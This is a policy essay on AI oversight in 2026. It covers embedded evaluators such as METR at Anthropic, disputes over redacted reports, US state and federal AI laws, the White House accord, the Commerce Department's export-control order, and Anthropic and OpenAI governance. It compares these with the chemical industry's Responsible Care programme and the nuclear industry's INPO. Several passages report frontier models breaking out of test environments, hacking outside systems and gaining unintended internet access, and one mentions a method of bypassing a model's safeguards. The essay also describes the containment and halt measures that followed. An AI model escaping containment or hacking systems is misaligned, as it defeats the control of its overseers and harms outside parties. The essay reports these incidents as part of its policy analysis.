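Anthropic's first announced partner was the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models pursue the goals people intend, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report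 it. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better than Anthropic paying Accenture, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Accenture's interest in selling Claude may be a bigger conflict than the evaluation fee. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A consultancy of that size can survive losing one evaluation contract, but if its evaluators published a damning report on Claude, they would hurt their own colleagues' sales. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verification organizations to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and the same reasoning applies to an evaluator that makes money from the product it evaluates.

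The companies and their evaluators were soon arguing about publication. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarizes the Reuters story, Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

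Two days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could demand the removal of some sensitive findings but could not block METR from publishing its conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

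A developer's right to redact an outside review turned out to be closer to a veto than it sounds. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

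Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, given Armstrong and colleagues' warning about what rivals do with such information. But METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently. Giving the full version to a second evaluator, or to an oversight body of the kind Kalkar and colleagues propose, would allow a check on that judgement without helping competitors.

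### How close should an evaluator get?

The strongest argument for embedding evaluators is that a lot happens before a model is released. People inside the company can watch a model being trained, see how staff use it and ask them why they made a decision. Outsiders often get partial information and very little time. An embedded team could also examine every model instead of visiting once a year. In the earlier illustration of drift, perfect checks allowed one unit of drift when done at every release and six when done yearly.

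METR's work at Anthropic suggests that close access can lead an evaluator to disagree substantively with a developer. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator without such access could hardly have reached that view with any confidence, and one captured by the company would probably not have disclosed it.

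But access makes evaluators dependent even if the developer pays them nothing. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, in effect credits for running their models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment involving several companies, METR stood by its conclusions but disclosed that its need for good working relationships had affected the work. It let companies take a "silent exit", set a high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

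Few auditors are this candid, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But the weak claims METR drops may be the unflattering ones, which would make the published picture slightly too favorable even if every sentence in it is true. Letting companies leave quietly could have a larger effect if those with the most to hide are the ones that leave. In Gujarat, around three in ten plants filed no audit under either system, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that under the old system it was especially dirty plants that didn't file.

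The auditors in Gujarat depended on factories for money, and they could report honestly once the money came from elsewhere. A central fund would not be enough for AI evaluators, because they also need a developer's permission to examine its systems. If the developer can refuse to invite them back, they still have a reason to please it, whoever pays them. A legal right of access may therefore matter more to an organization like METR than a new source of funding.

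A shared outlook is harder to deal with. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and frontier developers' staff, who often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. This entanglement also makes it harder to convince the public. According to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026), most people agree that the industry needs oversight, but few trust the companies or the safety advocates who come from inside them.

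The Gujarat results are only partly reassuring. Auditors who had filed false reports became much more truthful when their incentives changed, so working closely with a client had not permanently corrupted them. But they were mostly faking numbers they could have measured. An evaluator who shares a developer's blind spot is reporting honestly, so bonuses and fines won't reveal a danger that neither of them has imagined.

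Regularly rotating auditors would help, but Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay with a company for more than a year when its affairs take a long time to learn, as a frontier developer's surely do. It might be better to leave the embedded team in place and have a second team repeat part of its work. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated auditors' work never audited those plants themselves, so they had no clients there to protect. For AI, the second team could come from a government testing institute or from a university group with different views about which risks matter. Under a voluntary arrangement, though, the second team would need the developer's permission.

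## Which AI safety institutions exist, and what can they compel?

An evaluator who needs a developer's permission sees only what the developer agrees to show. A law can remove the need for permission, but as of December 2026 most AI safety laws only make developers publish documents and report accidents. Very few bodies can test a model without its developer's permission or take it off the market.

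| Law or body | Require disclosure | Test models or require audits | Fine developers | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Yes | Yearly outside audit | Civil penalties | No |
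| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Standards and a register for auditors, but no duty to hire one | No | No |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Trial of outside verification | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
| EU AI Office, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
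| US Commerce Department, through export controls | No | No | Yes | In effect, yes |
| White House accord, since 29 September 2026 | No | Promised by six companies | No | No |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the widest powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, it can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and tell the maker to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with a turnover of $50 billion that refused could be fined $1.5 billion. That is far more than any American state can impose, though well short of the $10 billion fine in the earlier deterrence example. The office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and developers do not need its approval to release a model.

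CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have staff who can test frontier models, but neither has a legal right to access them. A developer that expects a bad result, or is in a hurry, can decline to provide its model.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept American testing voluntary. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement, as Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes. It also gave no role to CAISI, and a Commerce Department spokesperson would not discuss the omission with Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic averaged 26 days between models in the second half of the year, and a developer working at that pace that allowed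 the full 30 days could have its next model ready before the government had finished testing the last one.

### Trust but verify

Under SB 53, California lets developers write their own safety rules and then requires them to follow those rules. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. Ziosi and colleagues explain in the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law that frontier companies design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims.

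California requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do if a model fails. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that hides an incident, publishes something materially false or breaks its own framework.

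The weakness is that a developer can be held only to what it has promised. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps non-experts complete more than 20% of the steps in making a weapon, while another promises to take "appropriate measures". A single test result could prove that the first company broke its promise, but a hundred might not be enough to prove that the second did. Developers therefore have a reason to be vague unless someone sets a minimum level of detail. Ziosi and colleagues list the detail of frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

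California also has few ways so far to verify what AI developers tell it. It has no inspectors with a right to test a model. Officials can read incident reports, compare a company's documents and listen to whistleblowers, whom the law protects. They may well catch a lie that way, but they are unlikely to find a danger that the developer has missed.

The Carnegie report came out in November 2026, ten months after SB 53 took effect. Ziosi and colleagues found that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns, and that New York and Illinois had adopted similar laws. They call SB 53 a critical first step, but say California still has to strengthen the supply of evaluators, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Ten months is too short a time to tell whether the law has made any model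 safer. Since it is supposed to generate evidence for later rules, a fairer early test is whether officials have learned anything that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The list of contributors shows how small this field is. Since working on the report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report whose certification scheme would shield developers from some lawsuits, now works at OpenAI.

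New York's version starts on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Audits without auditors, and auditors without audits

Illinois goes further than California by requiring a yearly independent audit. Its SB 315 also sets rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. But the developer must arrange the audit, as the factories in Gujarat did. Auditors there reported honestly only after someone else chose and paid them.

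California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or carry out an AI audit. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire a good auditor, though the state can remove bad ones from the register.

Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme for IVOs, so a bill could follow in early 2027. Connecticut will set the risk standards for its pilot. Together, the Illinois duty, the California register and the Connecticut standards would make a fairly complete system, but no state has all three.

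The Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on some of these measures, compares AI auditors to accountants, who stake their reputation on a client's books. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen had a strong reputation to lose and still approved the accounts, so the example offers limited reassurance that this incentive keeps auditors honest.

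The timetable is also slow, since the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. If Anthropic kept releasing a model every 26 days, it would release about 15 more before then.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors much sooner than that. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

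The companies agreed that anyone training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it pursues the intended goals, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
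3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". It had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

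The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check. That could be useful if they can criticise the drafts. But as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines without anyone completing an audit.

The administration argues that cooperation works better than regulation, a preference the vice president stressed on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. I think many readers would agree that speed is a better argument.

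If the auditors start work in January, six companies will have outside audits a year before any American law requires one. Congress can copy whatever works, and the accord leaves room for later laws. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Critics reply that the companies still assess their own work. "No industry gets to police itself," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She said the companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

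On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can do little if executives ignore it. The board committee should deal with this problem, but it is the one layer the companies have promised only to "aim" to convene.

The public also seems unconvinced. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, before the signing, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The same article reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation won't help persuade sceptics that the government will be strict about the accord,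 though it doesn't make the accord a bad one.

A public promise can still have some legal force. American consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer could be sued for advertising an independent auditor it didn't have, though probably not for hiring a lenient one.

### What Congress has proposed

Several proposals in Congress would give federal officials the powers the accord lacks, but none has become law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI in statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would also override state laws on AI development for three years. LawAI called it the best attempt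 so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but argued that Congress should narrow the override and strengthen the federal powers before passing it.

The two representatives followed it in July with a more targeted bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with the developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly compliance audit. The largest would have to retain an IVO that could access unredacted records at any time. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit the vagueness that SB 53 allows. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per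 day.

The IVO would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A very dangerous model could meet this standard. If a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes, even though most people would probably refuse a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer would have an incentive to overstate.

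The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that only the developer's own staff use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

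A developer that defied an order could be fined $10 million a day. The developer in the earlier example, with sales of $500 million a month, or nearly $17 million a day, would lose less money by ignoring the order and paying the fine. But the bill also makes wilful violations a crime, which is likely to worry executives more. An order would cover only one model, and at Anthropic's recent pace a company would release one or two successors within 45 days.

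The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Other proposals are at an even earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. In November, Jacobs and two colleagues published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would include an emergency power to stop dangerous models. They are still taking advice on the text.

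### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal law. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children.

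Supporters of an override want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork", as Representative Scott Peters put it in a statement from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help consumers and industry only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

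The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. Only three states have frontier safety laws, and they define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. A developer can comply with all three by reporting incidents on New York's schedule and getting the audit Illinois requires. Many more states could pass conflicting laws, and the patchwork would then become a real problem.

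An override also risks leaving no state able to step in if the federal agency turns out to be timid or underfunded. The SAFE AI Act outline instead treats federal law as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could add stronger protections. The outline suggests that Congress could create an emergency power without taking any power away from the states. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft combine an emergency power with an override because their sponsors think that bargain can pass.

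Trump has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" laws, refer them to a Justice Department task force, and consider them when handing out broadband money. By April 2026 the administration had missed deadlines for this work, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

### Who can stop a dangerous release?

The US government has shown that it can take a model offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night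 (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly uses such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never issued one this broad. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that the weaknesses involved were minor and also present in other models. Commerce ended the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

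The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Export law restricts the release of controlled technology to foreigners, but someone who asks a chatbot a question does not receive the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether each answer might count as controlled technology, but objects that the letter named the models, not their answers, and that Commerce has previously said potential access to technology is not a release. A developer that challenged a future letter might therefore win, though few companies would want to fight the government over national security while their main product was offline.

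A secret letter is a poor substitute for a safety law because other developers cannot learn from it what they have to fix. It also invites suspicion. Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. But Just Security also argues that Commerce may have no option except one-off private orders unless Washington considers broader safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency procedure, although they might still try export controls on other grounds.

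As of December 2026, the Commerce Department is the only American body that can stop a dangerous release against the developer's will, and it would have to stretch export law to do so. The EU AI Office can order a model off the European market. No American, British or EU body has to approve a frontier model before release, so the Commerce Department or the AI Office would first have to notice the danger. If the developer had already published the weights, an order would come too late.

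## Can developers police themselves?

Governments can rarely stop a release, so the decision usually falls to the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some control to people who are supposed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits, and frontier developers also publish safety frameworks. Other dangerous industries tried supervising themselves long before AI companies did, and their results varied widely.

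### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), this status protects directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. It does much less to make them put safety first, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose.

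The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, is meant to be the stronger safeguard. It elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders control the election of the other three through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, however much new stock Anthropic sells.

| Position | Who fills it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five trustees | The existing trustees, by majority vote | They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board in advance |
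| Three of the trust's directors | The trustees | No approval needed |
| The trust's fourth director | The trustees | A board committee can refuse the choice and call a staff vote |
| Three other directors | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote | Most of the founders must agree |

The fourth seat decides who has the majority. Anthropic's employees make the choice if the committee objects to the trust's candidate, or if the trust tries to dismiss that director without alleging misconduct, so in a serious dispute the trust can count on only three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, notes that one member of the committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive.

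One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving the trust with three of the six directors. Under the charter in force before the share sale, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). He would therefore have had the final word if the trust's three directors had opposed the other three. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

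Outside investors have very little say in Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. Public shareholders hold 49.9% of the votes, which matter only if the founders cannot agree. The founders' votes then follow the public vote.

It is harder to establish who could abolish the trust. In June, before Anthropic published its filing, Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, covered a paper by the legal scholars Fried and Reiter under a headline warning that Wall Street could veto the company's safety mission. The charter had no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was secret at the time, let some large majority of shareholders dissolve it. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded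 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is better than an investor veto, but founders and employees also own a lot of Anthropic stock. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of theirs, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove it.

The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave. Mowshowitz doubts that the trustees are the right people, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and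 a Harvard physicist. They could recognise a badly run company, but their ability to recognise a dangerous model depends on who advises them.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic has to notify the trust before some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trustees would have to act through the directors they appoint. This may work for a slow change of direction, but replacing a director is a poor way to stop one release when new models arrive every few weeks.

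### The OpenAI precedent

OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls the episode to ask who at Anthropic could say no.

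OpenAI's board had a clear legal right to act as it did. It lost because employees could leave for a competitor and take most of the company's value with them. Many employees also owned shares they hoped to sell. Anthropic's rules now give employees a formal vote in a dispute over the trust's fourth director, which at least provides an orderly procedure. But if staff side with a popular chief executive, as they did at OpenAI, the vote will confirm his power.

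When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, held only about a quarter of the profit-seeking company's shares, but it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's own directors choose their successors. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a release, and an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. On paper, this duty is stricter than that of Anthropic's directors, who may weigh safety against shareholders' financial interests.

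OpenAI's foundation and company had nearly the same directors when the new structure began, and Altman sat on both boards. A foundation cannot do much to restrain a company's directors if they are also the foundation's directors. Anthropic's trustees are at least separate from its board. But OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so state attorneys general can sue it for abandoning its purpose. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer.

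Either arrangement has very few precedents. Gioino counts three for-profit companies that have given power over investors to guardians of a mission. It failed at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose board has fought its parent company, Unilever, over political activism. OpenAI has already had one crisis, and Anthropic is the third company. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the first two are not encouraging.

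### Promises a company makes to itself

A safety framework covers decisions that a board may never see, such as which tests a model must pass before release. The developer writes the framework, judges whether it has complied and can rewrite the rules. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, but a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore avoid punishment by openly weakening a commitment before acting against it.

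Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe.

That argument is reasonable, since in Gan's race model a developer that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But it was just as true in 2023, when the promise was easier to make because Anthropic was further from having to keep it. The company gave up the commitment as the situation it was written for came closer. Anyone relying on a voluntary framework should expect the same from other developers.

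Anthropic's share filing offers similar evidence. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also concludes that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Anthropic could afford a short pause. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, and that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. That money alone would cover payments at this rate for about 20 months, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Over the longer term, though, Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Investors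 without votes cannot order the company to hurry, but it signed these contracts on the assumption that it would keep growing fast.

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop some of its training, at least briefly. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

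These are real precautions, and OpenAI lost research time to the pauses during a fierce competition. But both pauses were shorter than Anthropic's usual gap between models. That was long enough for OpenAI to fix a leak in its containment, but a pause to solve a problem nobody understands might last months or years, and no frontier developer has yet tried one.

The September pause also came after something had gone wrong. Most industries learn from accidents, which works well if the first ones are small. A framework is supposed to do better by committing the company before it knows how much a pause will cost. So far, the record suggests that developers will pause after a visible incident but are reluctant to commit to pausing because of a forecast.

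### How Responsible Care failed

A company may find a promise easier to keep if its competitors have to make the same one. The American chemical industry tried this in 1989 with its Responsible Care programme. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

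The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, so a company could have satisfied it by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

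In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

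A pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency response. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in each branch of the industry, and scored every plant by how far it was above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

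Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were companies with well-known names. In the main analysis, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members, even though the dirtiest plants usually have the most room to improve. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same pace.

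King and Lenox suggest that the programme helped poor performers pass as careful companies. They could join and then point to their membership after an accident. Outsiders then found it harder to tell which companies deserved pressure, so members had less reason to spend money on cutting pollution.

The evidence that the programme made members worse is not very strong. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each company with itself at different times and so removes any permanent differences between companies. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left after 1990, so the analysis had few changes in membership to draw on. King and Lenox were more confident that Responsible Care had not helped its members than that it had harmed them.

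Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later addressed the main problem, which is that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. A company might join because it expects trouble cutting pollution, or because it was about to cut pollution anyway. Either would distort a simple comparison of members and non-members. They looked for pressures that might push a company to join without affecting the plant they were studying. For example, if local politics forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but pollution at its Louisiana plant shouldn't change as a direct result.

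Gamper-Rabindran and Finger analyzed data from 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. In the raw figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year during the 1990s, compared with 2.6% for non-members. But when the researchers compared similar plants and corrected for which companies joined, membership did not reduce pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, it raised this measure of air pollution by 7 to 9%, which would cancel more than a year of the average plant's progress.

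The method assumes that adopting a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for the owner to clean up another, which may not always hold. Still, two studies with different methods found no benefit to members. The gap between the raw and corrected figures is relevant to AI too, because developers that sign safety pledges may look more careful than those that don't, even if the pledges change nothing.

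### Why nuclear operators did better

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like and where managers tend to hide problems.

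INPO then scores each plant and shows the companies' chief executives how they compare in a private meeting. An executive with a bad score has to face colleagues who know that an accident at that plant could close their own. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the scores when it sets premiums, so companies with poor scores pay more.

Unlike the chemical association, INPO can turn to a powerful regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO hardly ever needs to call on the commission, because everyone knows it can.

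Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry's record supports this, since American reactors have had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in 1980 and no other accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. But the regulator also tightened its rules over the same years and operators gained experience, which may explain some of the improvement. Nearly every operator joined INPO at once, so there is no comparison group, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say is common with schemes in concentrated industries. The statistical evidence that Responsible Care failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that INPO worked, though the account of how INPO changes behaviour is convincing.

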